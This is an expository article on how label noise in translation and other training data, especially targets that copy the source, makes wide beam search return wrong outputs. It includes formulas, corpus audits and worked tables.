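# Label noise in training data and its effect on the outputs of beam search

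## Sequence models, beam search and wrong training targets

A sequence model is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an input and the tokens written so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It learns from examples that each pair an input with a target, the output that the model should produce. Label noise means that some examples have targets that are wrong for their inputs. In the classic case of machine translation, the input might be a German sentence and the target should be its English translation, but a noisy example has something else as its target, such as a copy of the German sentence.

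A trained model supplies only probabilities, and a separate procedure uses them to choose an output. For translation, that procedure has mostly been beam search, which builds outputs from left to right and keeps only the few most probable partial outputs at each step. The effect of label noise depends on how many are kept, which is called the beam width. A small, seemingly harmless share of wrong targets can spoil the output of a wide search while doing much less damage to that of a narrow one.

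### From token probabilities to whole outputs

Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of an output, where the last token is always a special end-of-sequence marker. The probability of the whole output is then a product:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. The product is the likelihood of the output. The end marker matters because it gives stopping its own probability, like any other token.

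Products of numbers below one shrink fast. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give a sentence a likelihood of about 0.12, so a model can be quite sure of every single word and still leave most of its probability to other sentences. (In practice software adds up logarithms, which gives the same ranking without the vanishingly small numbers.)

Training adjusts the token probabilities to fit the examples. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, write for a target t₁, …, tₙ as

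L = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x)

At each position the model sees the input and the earlier tokens of the target, and it pays a penalty that grows as the probability of the next target token falls. To see where this leads, suppose that one situation, the same input with the same preceding tokens, comes up many times in the data, and that token w follows in a fraction q(w) of the cases. The average loss there is

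− Σ q(w) log p(w) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The loss treats correct and wrong targets alike. If 98 targets in 100 begin with the right word and two with a wrong one, the loss is lowest when the model gives these words probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. A model that gave the wrong word zero probability would have a much higher loss, because the penalty −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

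Real training sets seldom contain the same sentence a hundred times, but a neural network pools evidence from similar inputs, which is how it can translate new sentences. It pools mistakes in the same way. If a thousand training examples each copy a different source sentence as the target, the network can learn the pattern "the target equals the source" and apply it to a sentence it has never seen. The loss pushes the network toward the frequencies in the training data, but how closely a finite network matches them has to be measured.

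### Beam search and sampling

The mode is the single output with the highest probability. Looking for it seems the obvious thing to do with a trained model, and it is what Ott and colleagues set as their aim at test time. The obstacle is the number of candidates. With a vocabulary of 40,000 word pieces, the size they used, there are about 10⁹² different strings of twenty tokens. An exact search, meaning one that always finds the mode, therefore cannot proceed by listing them, and practical systems settle for beam search. It has one main setting, the beam width k:

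1. Start with a single empty partial output, whose log-probability is zero.
2. Extend every partial output in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, and add the log-probability of the new token to its score.
3. Keep the k extensions with the highest scores, out of all of them together, and discard the rest for good.
4. Set aside as finished any survivor that ends in the end-of-sequence marker.
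5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a stopping rule applies.
6. Return the finished candidate with the highest score.

*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) describes two stopping rules for beam search. One toolkit stops as soon as the top candidate in the beam is finished, and another system stops once it has k finished candidates. The first rule is safe when the score is a plain log-probability, because adding tokens to a candidate can only lower its score.

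With k = 1, beam search becomes greedy search, which takes the most probable next token at every step and never revisits a choice. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy search takes A and returns an output with probability 0.30. A beam of width 2 keeps both tokens and finds the output that starts with B, which has probability 0.36. The greedy result is a search error, meaning that the search returned an output less probable than the mode. Wider beams normally make fewer such errors, but this isn't guaranteed in any single case, because an extra partial output may later displace the one that would have led to the best result.

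Likelihood favours short outputs because each added token multiplies it by a number no greater than one. Five tokens with a probability of 0.7 each have a likelihood of 0.17, while ten tokens at 0.8 each have a likelihood of only 0.11, even though every token in the longer output is more probable. The common correction is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens and would rank the longer output first in this example. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a version used in a large commercial system, together with a penalty for leaving parts of the input untranslated. With length normalisation, the search no longer looks for the mode. It also needs a different stopping rule, as Yang and colleagues point out, because an unfinished candidate's average can still rise after the first candidate has finished.

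Sampling is the main alternative to beam search. It draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities until it draws the end marker. An output with a probability of 0.02 therefore appears in about one in fifty samples, regardless of how probable the other outputs are. Most practical versions adjust the distribution first. Temperature sampling sharpens or flattens it; top-k sampling draws from only the k most probable tokens; nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold.

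In 2026, the choice of decoding procedure depends mostly on the task. According to *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), beam search does well where the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation, and is less suited to dialogue or stories. The survey lists temperature sampling among the most common methods for large language models. Greedy search is also still used. Google used it for results in its report on the Gemini models, and the standard programming interfaces offer it. Some translation researchers no longer search for the most probable output and instead use minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which chooses the candidate most similar on average to outputs sampled from the model. Beam search is now also used to choose between steps of reasoning, which a separate model scores.

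### The puzzle of wide beams

Whether a search helps is a question about quality, and the model's own probability cannot settle it. Most experiments in this area use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap of word sequences between a translation and a human reference. In the form that Yang and colleagues give,

BLEU = bp · exp(¼ Σₙ₌₁..₄ log pₙ), with bp = min(1, e^(1 − 1/r))

Here pₙ is the share of the n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, and r is the length of the output divided by the length of the reference. The formula gives a number between 0 and 1, which people multiply by 100. The brevity penalty, bp, multiplies the score of an output three quarters as long as the reference by 0.72, so a 40 becomes a 29. BLEU is crude, and a good paraphrase can lose many points. But it is sufficient for detecting an output in the wrong language, which shares little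 with the reference beyond names and numbers.

Phrase-based systems, which preceded neural ones, assembled translations from a stored table of phrases. Widening the beam in these systems generally raised both the model's score and the quality of the translation, with diminishing returns, and widths of 100 to 500 were ordinary. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested widths up to 1,000 in eight translation directions, using neural systems that the University of Edinburgh had built for a 2016 evaluation. Wider beams again found translations with better model scores, but the quality of the translations fell.

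From Czech to English, without length normalisation, the BLEU score rose from 29.7 with greedy search to 30.5 at beam width 4, then fell to 28.5 at width 100. With length normalisation, the score held at 30.9 from width 12 to width 100 but slipped to 29.9 by width 1,000. Across the eight translation directions, the best width was between 4 and about 30 without normalisation and mostly between 30 and 50 with it. In at least one direction, German to English, the normalised score reached 37.6 and stayed there up to width 1,000.

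Koehn and Knowles gave shorter translations as the main cause of the decline in quality with wider beams. Yang and colleagues, who named this decline the "beam search curse", note that neural systems had by then settled on tiny beams, with a width of 3 at Google and 5 at Facebook. If a wider beam mostly removes search errors, and the output gets worse as a result, then narrow beams give good translations partly because they miss bad ones that the model rates highly. Something in the data, the training or the form of the model must cause those high ratings. Ott and colleagues traced much of the damage to wrong targets, specifically copied source sentences.

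### Wrong targets in real corpora

Translation systems need millions of sentence pairs, far more than anyone could commission from translators, so developers collect text from multilingual websites and use software to match the sentences. The raw data can be very poor. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, read 200 German–English pairs from the unfiltered ParaCrawl corpus and found 23% of them acceptable, by a lenient standard that accepted pairs made up mostly of names and numbers. In 41%, the two sentences were not translations of each other. Another 23% had text in the wrong language, including 10% with English on both sides and 10% with German on both sides. In 4%, the source and target were identical, and most of the rest were fragments or stray markup. They caution that such figures depend heavily on how the crawl was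 done, and 200 pairs is also a small sample.

Filtered corpora are better, but many of their sentence pairs are still not reasonable translations. For *Quality Beyond A Glance* (van Noord, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators judged 200 pairs per corpus and language in four released collections, which together pair English with eleven other languages. Reasonable translations made up 31% of CCAligned, 38% of CCMatrix, 51% of ParaCrawl and 64% of the second release of MaCoCu. The annotators often disagreed, especially over Maltese and Montenegrin, and not every corpus covers every language, but the corpora ranked in the same order on the four languages they all share.

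Translation data is worst for small languages. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, checked samples of 100 pairs in Lombard, which has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. The largest collection, NLLB, has 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, but 99 of the 100 sampled were unusable. The cleanest data comes from institutions that routinely translate their documents. *UPRPRC* (2025) rebuilds a corpus from United Nations documents and puts its alignment accuracy at roughly 94 to 99%, depending on the language model used as judge.

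Wrong labels are common outside translation too. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 of them. These are test items, so they show only that careful people let such errors through, not how many there are in training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) audited training data from SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks in which automatic tests decide whether a model's code counts as correct. For 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged, it found tests liable to reject valid solutions. About half of these findings involved behaviour that the task description never asked for. The findings came mostly from language models, but repairs support them. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the description, the base model passed on average 2.1 more of its eight attempts,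 while tasks they had left alone showed no change. The error in this case is in the verdict on an output, and there need not be any wrong target.

The overall share of bad examples is a poor guide to the harm they do. When van Noord and colleagues trained translation systems on the full corpora, CCMatrix gave the best system in every language it covered except Croatian, even though most of its pairs had failed the human check. It was also by far the largest corpus. When cut to the size of MaCoCu, which was cleaner, it gave worse systems than MaCoCu in four of six languages by their count. A model can evidently perform well despite many bad pairs if it has enough good ones. Copies are more worrying, and they occur even in standard research data. Ott and colleagues counted a target as a copy if at least half of the distinct words in the source and target, ignoring punctuation and numbers, appeared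 in both. By that definition, 1.1 to 2.0% of the training pairs were copies in the English–German and English–French data of WMT'14, a widely used set from an annual translation competition. The English–French part has 35.5 million pairs, so even the lower figure would mean about 390,000 copies. The hand-curated test sets contained none.

Filtering can make the problem of copied source text worse. A common way to clean a web corpus is to have a multilingual model turn each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning, rank the sentence pairs by how similar their vectors are, and train on the top-ranked pairs. An exact copy has the same vector as its source, so it ranks at the top. Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025), in *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*, ranked the English–Tamil part of CCMatrix with three such models and asked professional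 translators to examine random samples from the top 100,000 pairs. Wholly or partly copied text made up 11% of the sample under one model, 51% under another and 84% under the third.

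## Theory: how a rare wrong target becomes the most probable output

Targets that copy the source can be a problem even when they make up only one or two per cent of a corpus, although a model trained on CCMatrix, where most sentence pairs are bad, can translate well. The two kinds of bad target differ in how they spread over the possible outputs. When software matches a German sentence with the wrong English one, the target could be almost any English sentence, and a second mistake on a similar input would probably produce a different one. But each input has exactly one copy, so all the probability that a model gives to copying goes to a single output, while many correct translations share the rest.

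### When a wrong output is the mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, turned this observation into a short calculation. (MAP, for "maximum a posteriori", is the usual name for choosing the most probable output.) Suppose that a share ε of the targets comes from a noise distribution w, and the rest from a clean distribution c that contains only correct outputs. For an input x, the distribution of targets is then a mixture:

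P(y | x) = (1 − ε) · c(y | x) + ε · w(y | x)

Let there be N correct outputs, all equally likely, and K wrong outputs, also equally likely, with no output on both lists. Each correct output has probability (1 − ε)/N and each wrong one has ε/K. A wrong output is the mode when

ε/K > (1 − ε)/N, which rearranges to ε > K/(N + K)

Yoshida and colleagues consider two cases, each with ten wrong outputs. A simple subject-verb-object sentence might have 20 good translations. The threshold is then 10/30, so a correct translation remains the most probable output until a third of the targets are wrong. The other case is the abstract of a scientific paper, which might have 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable versions, giving a threshold of about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one target in a trillion were wrong, each of the ten wrong outputs would have a probability of 10⁻¹³, against roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹ for each good abstract. Sampling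 from a perfect model of this data would produce a wrong output about once in a trillion draws, while an exact search would return one every time.

Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs "low-entropy distractors". Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For K equally likely outputs it is log₂ K bits, which gives 3.3 bits for the noise in the second case and 100 bits for the good abstracts. Noise is low-entropy when it falls on one or a few outputs per input.

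Real outputs are not equally likely, so the calculation needs a small change. Let a be the probability of the most probable correct output under the clean distribution, and b the probability of the most probable wrong output under the noise distribution. The wrong output is the mode when ε > a/(a + b). Apart from ε, only a and b matter, so noise that looks diffuse can still produce a wrong mode if b is high enough. If software pairs sentences at random, for example, b is the frequency of the most common sentence in the target language. Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), examines this frequency in Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament proceedings. The most common English "text" in its German–English part is the empty one. About 0.39% of the 1.9 million pairs have a German text with at least one letter and an empty English side. Half of these German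 texts have 35 characters or more, and the longest has 884.

### How the threshold falls with length

The number of correct outputs grows with length because a longer sentence usually offers more choices in how to translate it. Ott and colleagues list active or passive constructions, optional articles and prepositions, and more or less literal wording. A source sentence can also leave out something that the target language has to express, such as gender or number. Many of these choices are two-way. If a sentence of n tokens offers one independent two-way choice per token, it has 2ⁿ correct translations, and the threshold for a single wrong output is 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

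| Length n in tokens | Equally likely correct outputs, 2ⁿ | Noise share above which one wrong output is the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | about 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about one in a million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about one in a trillion |

Each extra token roughly halves the share of noisy targets needed to make a wrong output the most probable one. If 1% of training targets are copies of the source, the copy becomes the most probable output at a length of seven tokens, when there are 128 correct translations.

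One two-way choice per token is a plausible assumption. On held-out English–French data, the model of Ott and colleagues had a perplexity of 2.56, which corresponds to an average cross-entropy loss of 1.4 bits per token, a little more than one two-way choice. For English–German, the perplexity was 6.36, or 2.7 bits. Both figures somewhat overstate the variety of correct translations because they also include the model's errors and the noise in the data.

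Yoshida's thesis states the general rule in bits. If correct outputs have h bits of entropy per token, there are about 2^(hn) typical outputs of length n, and a wrong output with probability p is more probable than each of them once hn exceeds log₂(1/p). For the empty English texts in Europarl, log₂(1/0.0039) is about 8, so about eight two-way choices are enough to make the empty output more probable than any typical translation. Even rare choices add up over a long text. A 500-character translation with one two-way choice every 25 characters has 20 bits of entropy, so the empty output would be more probable than the typical translations unless its probability were below about one in a million.

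The mode of a distribution, its most probable outcome, can be quite unlike a typical draw. The thesis illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time, but the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, because each flip is more likely to land heads than tails. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account of text, in which a random draw is almost never the mode. It falls instead in the typical set, where the probability per token is close to the value implied by the entropy.

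This gap makes it harder for a wrong output to become the mode. Another example in the thesis has sentences of four words, such as "Joe eats delicious toast". Each slot has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with a probability of 1% each. About 66% of draws consist of four rare words, and each of these sentences has a probability of 10⁻⁸. The sentence made of the four common words has a probability of 10⁻⁴. A wrong output with a probability just above 10⁻⁸ is therefore more probable than a typical correct sentence, but it needs a probability of about 10⁻⁴ to become the mode.

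Trained translation models also have such peaks. Ott and colleagues found that the five outputs of a beam search of width 5 held 14.6% of their English–French model's probability, while 10,000 random samples covered only 24.9%. The best of the five must therefore have held at least 2.9% on average, so a copy with a probability of 1 or 2% would rank below it. Short and formulaic sentences probably raise this average. The peak can be far lower for long sentences, so copies should become the mode for long inputs first. Because the table assumes equally likely outputs, it probably overstates the problem.

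### Why a classifier tolerates more noise

Wrong labels are much less dangerous in classification, as the formula K/(N + K) shows. A classifier chooses among C classes, and usually only one is right for a given input, so N = 1. Uniform label noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes, so K = C − 1. The threshold is then (C − 1)/C, the limit that *Label Noise* (2024) gives for this kind of noise. With ten classes, the right class remains the most probable until 90% of the labels are wrong. For an image dataset with 1,000 classes, *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) puts the threshold at 99.9%.

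The same limit follows from writing uniform noise as a mixture, as *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) does. With probability p, a random draw from all C classes replaces the true label. The draw can return the true label, so the share of wrong labels is (C − 1)p/C, a little less than p. The noise scales down all the clean probabilities by the same factor and then adds p/C to each, which leaves their order unchanged. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) uses this fact to prove that the most probable class stays the most probable, and the proof doesn't need the input to have only one right class.

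Concentrated noise lowers the threshold, but not by much. If all the wrong labels for an input are the same class, then N = 1 and K = 1, and the threshold is one half. *Label Noise* proves more generally that, for problems with one right class per input, the best possible classifier is unaffected exactly when the true label remains the most frequent one for every input. A wrong class thus needs about half of the labels to become the most probable output, whereas a wrong translation needs about one target in a million if there are 2²⁰ equally likely correct ones. The noise is equally concentrated in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the correct targets are spread over different outputs.

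A classifier also becomes fragile when the right answer is uncertain. Suppose careful annotators would label an input A in 55% of cases and B in 45%. If one in ten of the A labels then turns into a B, the shares become 49.5% and 50.5%, so B becomes the top class with errors in only 5.5% of all labels.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, November 2026) offers a partial analogue in classification. Khan and Misri fine-tuned a model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle it. They used 2,818 training messages that a language model had written and labelled, and deliberately made 20% of the labels wrong. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other options, accuracy on 1,065 test messages fell by 3.4 points from 86.9%. When the wrong labels for each option were all the same alternative, accuracy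 fell by 7.4 points. That alternative was also the option earlier models most easily confused with the right one, so similarity may explain part of the gap. Each result comes from a single run.

The threshold doesn't explain either loss, because 20% noise is below it even when the noise is fully concentrated. The threshold applies to a model that fits the label frequencies exactly, which a network trained on a few thousand examples won't do. Khan and Misri also trained a simple classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences. With 40% of the labels wrong, closer to the threshold of one half, it lost 19.5 points with spread noise and 35.1 with concentrated noise.

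*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) better isolated the effect of concentrating wrong labels on one option, although the labels were in the prompt, not the training data. The main subject was Jev, a commercial model that also picks from a list of options. Bodner took questions that came with three correctly labelled examples and changed two or three of the labels, either to different wrong options or all to the same one. Performance fell by an average of 13.2 points more when the wrong labels were all the same. In a later test with new questions, the difference was 13.8 points for Jev and between 2.8 and 10.1 points for six other models. So the same number of wrong labels does more harm when they agree. However, these tasks have a single right answer, so they cannot show what happens when there are millions of right answers.

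### Noise that spoils samples but not the mode

High-entropy noise has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a uniform distribution over all good 100-word stories and then misspell each word independently with a probability of 10%. A sample from a perfect model of this data contains ten errors on average. The chance of a sample without errors is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 38,000. (The paper prints 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is wrong; that is the chance of misspelling all 100 words.)

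The mode, by contrast, has no errors. Each correct word has probability 0.9, while a particular misspelling of it has probability at most 0.1, or less if the word can go wrong in several ways. A story with one particular misspelling is therefore at least nine times less probable than the correct story, and a story with ten particular misspellings is at least 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times less probable. Stories with about ten errors dominate the samples only because there are so many of them. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten words out of 100, even before counting the different misspellings of each word.

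The arithmetic is the same as for classification. Once a story has fixed which word comes next, there is only one right spelling, so N = 1, and a misspelling could become the most probable form only if errors happened at least half the time. According to Yoshida's thesis, the same misspelled text could also come from several different stories and gain probability from each, so the error rate has to be low enough for this not to matter.

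Both kinds of noise can occur together. The thesis describes a television feed in which every frame has some random grain and one frame in a thousand is completely black. Sampling from a model trained to predict the next frame gives grainy pictures, like most of the real feed. Searching for the most probable frame removes the grain, but it gives a black screen when more than 1,000 equally likely pictures could come next, because each of them is then less probable than the black frame.

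In practice, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and temperatures below 1 suppress much of the high-entropy noise, but search has no equally general protection. Yoshida and colleagues point out that length normalisation does not help against copies of the source, because a copy is about as long as a translation. They propose searching only among outputs with a chosen property, such as a given length.

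### What the argument assumes

The calculation applies even to a perfect model. The training loss pushes the model to reproduce the mixture, including its bad mode, so a larger network or longer training would at best bring the model closer to that mixture. Yoshida's thesis therefore proposes the oracle criterion, which says that a decoding method should produce good outputs when applied to a perfect model of the training distribution. Searching for the mode fails this test whenever the data contain enough low-entropy noise.

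Yoshida and colleagues' "perfect" model matches the wider population that the data came from, not the training set itself. Most training inputs occur once, with one target, so a model that matched the training set exactly would give that target a probability of one. The probability would not be split among many correct outputs, which is what lets a noisy output rank first. A Spanish–English corpus may contain "Hola" only with the translation "Hello", but other translators would have written "Hello there" or "Greetings", and a good model should give those some probability too. The misspelled phrase "Hello wrold" has practically one correction. By this reasoning, a grammar-correction system should withstand far more low-entropy noise than a translation system.

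Eikema, in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, objects that this scenario is far from reality, since a model typically sees one valid target per input and has to pool evidence from similar contexts. Eikema hypothesises that the model sometimes pools contexts whose correct continuations differ, which spreads the probability too widely. Ott and colleagues found that their models spread too much probability over the possible outputs. This extra spread lowers the peak a in the formula a/(a + b), so less noise is enough to produce a bad mode. Eikema's objection also means that the training data may not be the only cause of bad modes.

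Some bad outputs seem to occur even without similar noise in the training data. *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (2021) describes translation models that gave empty outputs an unreasonably high probability although their training data had no empty targets. The mixture does not predict this when ε = 0. In his thesis, Yoshida accepts that this is an error of the model, but suggests that the model may be extrapolating from targets that break off early. In one Europarl pair, a German phrase that means "And the lyrics continue:" is translated as "And". If targets sometimes stop after one word, one might also stop before the first. This explanation is plausible, but the thesis has no count of such truncated targets, which are much harder to find than empty ones.

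The argument also holds only if the wrong output's probability does not fall too quickly as inputs get longer. The number of correct outputs grows exponentially with length, so the wrong output would have to become exponentially rarer to stay less probable than the most probable correct one. A constant rate of copying is therefore enough to make a copy the most probable output for long inputs, and so is a slowly falling rate. The relevant rate is the one for the given input, not the corpus average. If nearly all copies occurred in lists of names, a model could learn to give copies a very low probability elsewhere, and a copy would not be the most probable output for an ordinary sentence.

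Finally, the model must spread its probability over the many possible correct outputs. Yoshida's thesis applies the argument to chat models, whose training relies on human ratings, using the request "Write a sonnet about NLP" (natural language processing). Even at one bit per word, a 100-word sonnet has 2¹⁰⁰ good versions. If a model reproduced the distribution of all top-rated responses, "I can't" would be its most probable output unless either the probability that raters gave that reply top marks by mistake or the probability that the model produced it in the first place was below one in a quadrillion. Real chat models can be much less varied. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for such a sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the poems began with the word "Upon". With so little variety, individual correct outputs are more probable, and it takes more noise to displace them.

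## How a wider beam reaches the wrong output

When a copy of the source is the most probable output, an exact search returns it, but a narrow beam search usually does not. If 1% of the training targets are copies, the first word of a German source sentence has a probability of only about 0.01 as the first word of the output, and several English words are far more probable. Once that word is in the output, each later word of the copy is almost certain. But beam search ranks partial outputs of the same length, so its first ranking uses only the copy's least probable word, and a narrow beam drops the copy at that step.

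### Why the later tokens are almost certain

The mixture of clean and noisy targets gives the later probabilities directly. Write y₍<t₎ for the tokens before position t, and let c(y₍<t₎ | x) and w(y₍<t₎ | x) be the shares of clean and noisy targets that begin with those tokens. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a target with this beginning is noise is

πₜ = ε · w(y₍<t₎ | x) / [ε · w(y₍<t₎ | x) + (1 − ε) · c(y₍<t₎ | x)]

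and the probability of the next token is a weighted average of what the two kinds of target would contain there:

p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) = πₜ · w(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) + (1 − πₜ) · c(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Before the first token, π equals ε. Suppose ε is 0.01, all the noise consists of copies, and the source begins "Die Regierung hat" ("The government has"). Suppose also that one correct English translation in 1,000 begins with "Die", perhaps because it keeps a German title. The odds that the target is a copy start at 1 to 99. "Die" is 1,000 times as common at the start of a copy as of a translation, so it multiplies the odds by 1,000, to about 10 to 1, and π rises to 0.91. If "Regierung" is equally rare in translations that begin with "Die", the odds then reach about 10,000 to 1. The first token of the copy therefore has a probability of 0.011, the second 0.91 and the third more than 0.999.

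The product of these probabilities stays close to 0.01 however long the copy is. Nearly all of the drop in a copy's probability comes at the first token, while a translation loses some probability at almost every token. A neural network's training loss is lowest when its token probabilities equal these values, even though the network doesn't apply Bayes' rule explicitly. The context also makes it clear whether the output is a copy, because the output so far either matches the source or doesn't.

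The improbable token can come later in the sequence. If the source begins "Angela Merkel hat", most translations also begin with "Angela Merkel", so those words barely change π. The copy becomes improbable only at "hat", where it diverges from the translation.

Randomly mismatched targets lack this certainty. A few unrelated words may raise π here too, but they do not settle which word comes next.

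Ott and colleagues measured this pattern in their English–French model. They averaged the model's token probabilities at each of the first 15 positions for the human reference, the output of beam search with width 5, and a copy of the English source. The copy's first token had a very low probability, about equal to the rate of copies in the training data, but after three tokens the model continued the copy almost deterministically. Token probabilities were also high in the beam search outputs, where only 20% of tokens were below 0.7, and much lower in the references. Because these are averages over many sentences, they do not show how often a copy overtakes the best translation of its own source.

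The researchers first noticed the copies in random samples. They plotted the likelihood of samples for four test sentences against their BLEU scores, and for one sentence, a group of samples had extremely high likelihood but extremely low scores. These samples were nearly perfect copies of an English sentence about a television series. Beam search, unlike sampling, has to rank the first source word against other candidate words.

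### A worked example

Suppose a copy's first token has probability 0.01 and each later token has probability 0.99. At every step of a translation, the best token has probability 0.80 and four alternatives have 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, regardless of the earlier choices. The small remainder is spread over too many other tokens for any of them to matter. After t steps, the best partial translation has probability 0.8ᵗ and the copy has 0.01 · 0.99ᵗ⁻¹.

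| Step | Best partial translation | Partial copy | Rank of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.0100 | 6th |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.0099 | 10th |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.0098 | 14th |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.0097 | 18th |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.0096 | 17th |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.0095 | 20th |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.0094 | 16th |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.0093 | 18th |
| 9 | 0.134 | 0.0092 | 11th |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.0091 | 12th |
| 11 | 0.086 | 0.0090 | 2nd |
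| 21 | 0.0092 | 0.0082 | 2nd |
| 22 | 0.0074 | 0.0081 | 1st |

Only the best translation and those with one alternative token can rank above the copy. A translation with two alternatives is at least 100 times less probable than the best one, so it always ranks below the copy. Each step adds four translations with a single alternative, so the copy's rank gets worse at first. But the copy's probability relative to the translations also grows by a factor of 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, at every step. The copy overtakes translations with a 0.02 token at step 5, those with a 0.03 token at step 7, those with a 0.05 token at step 9, those with a 0.08 token at step 11, and the best translation at step 22.

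A beam of width 5 drops the copy at step 1, and a beam of width 10 drops it at step 3. Widths 18 and 19 keep it until step 6, and every width from 20 upwards keeps it to the end. If the outputs are 22 tokens long, widths up to 19 return the best translation because of a search error, while width 20 returns the copy, as an exact search would. If the outputs are 21 tokens long, every width returns the translation.

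These figures assume that the copy and the translation have equal lengths. Without length normalisation, a 22-token copy would score lower than a 21-token translation, but a copy of up to 31 tokens would score higher than a 22-token translation. With length normalisation, the translation's length doesn't matter in this example, because its average log-probability per token is always log 0.8. Any copy of 22 tokens or more has the better final score.

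The required beam width depends heavily on the rate of copying. If the copy's first token had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the copy would fall as low as 118th, at step 8, and would overtake the best translation at a length of 33. Cutting the copies to a tenth raises the required width almost sixfold but the required length only by half, so it would protect a beam of moderate width much better than it would protect an exact search. The width also depends on how fast the copy becomes certain. If its second and third tokens had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and later tokens 0.99, the copy would need a width of 30 and a length of 26.

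Token probabilities are less regular in real translations. The best token may have a probability of 0.3 at one position and 0.99 at the next, and choosing an alternative changes the probabilities that follow. A wider beam can also occasionally displace the best output. *Beam Search* (2022) gives an example of a graph search in which width 2 returns a worse solution than width 1.

Greedy search can also miss text that a language model has memorised, even when the text has a high probability. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe a passage from *The Great Gatsby* whose exact continuation has a probability of 14.3% under Llama 1 13B, although greedy search returns slightly different text. They use a modified beam search to find such continuations and their near-copies. For another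 passage and a related model, the near-exact versions it found had about 89% of the total probability estimated from 10,000 random samples, and the search took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

### Improbable early tokens in real searches

In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) found that many outputs that were not copies followed the same pattern of improbable early tokens and probable later ones. Cohen's doctoral thesis (2021), *Empirical Models of Heuristic Search in AI Planning and Neural Sequence Decoding*, gives the results in detail.

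The study rests on an idea from combinatorial search. A search discrepancy is a step at which an output contains a token other than the most probable one. Its size is the discrepancy gap:

gapₜ = maxᵥ log p(v | x, y₍<t₎) − log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

The thesis illustrates this with a French translation of "How are you?" that begins with "comment". For the next word, the model gives "vas" a probability of about 0.50, "est" 0.40 and "venu" 0.05. Their gaps are 0, 0.23 and 2.30. A gap of 2.30 means the chosen token is a tenth as probable as the best one. In the worked example, the copy's first token has a gap of log 80, or 4.38.

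Cohen and Beck tested translation from English into German and French on 3,003 sentences for each language, summarisation on 1,751 news texts from the Gigaword corpus, and image captioning on 5,000 images from the MSCOCO collection. They compared beam widths of 1, 3, 5, 25, 100 and 250, using length normalisation for translation and summarisation but not for captions. In every task, scores peaked at width 3 or 5 and were lower at width 250.

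Most discrepancies occurred near the start of the output. Wider beams produced more of these early discrepancies, with larger gaps, while the number at later positions stayed about the same. At width 5, 386 of the German translations began with a token that greedy search would not have chosen. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation of the same sentence and 169 scored worse. As the beam widened further, nearly all the added early discrepancies were in translations that scored worse than the greedy ones, and these discrepancies had much larger gaps than those in the improved translations.

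In the captions, later tokens gained far more log-probability than early ones lost. As the beam width increased from 1 to 250, the average log-probability of the first two tokens fell from −1.48 to −2.08, while that of all the remaining tokens together rose from −6.98 to −4.01. The discrepancies were mostly at the second token because almost every caption began with "a".

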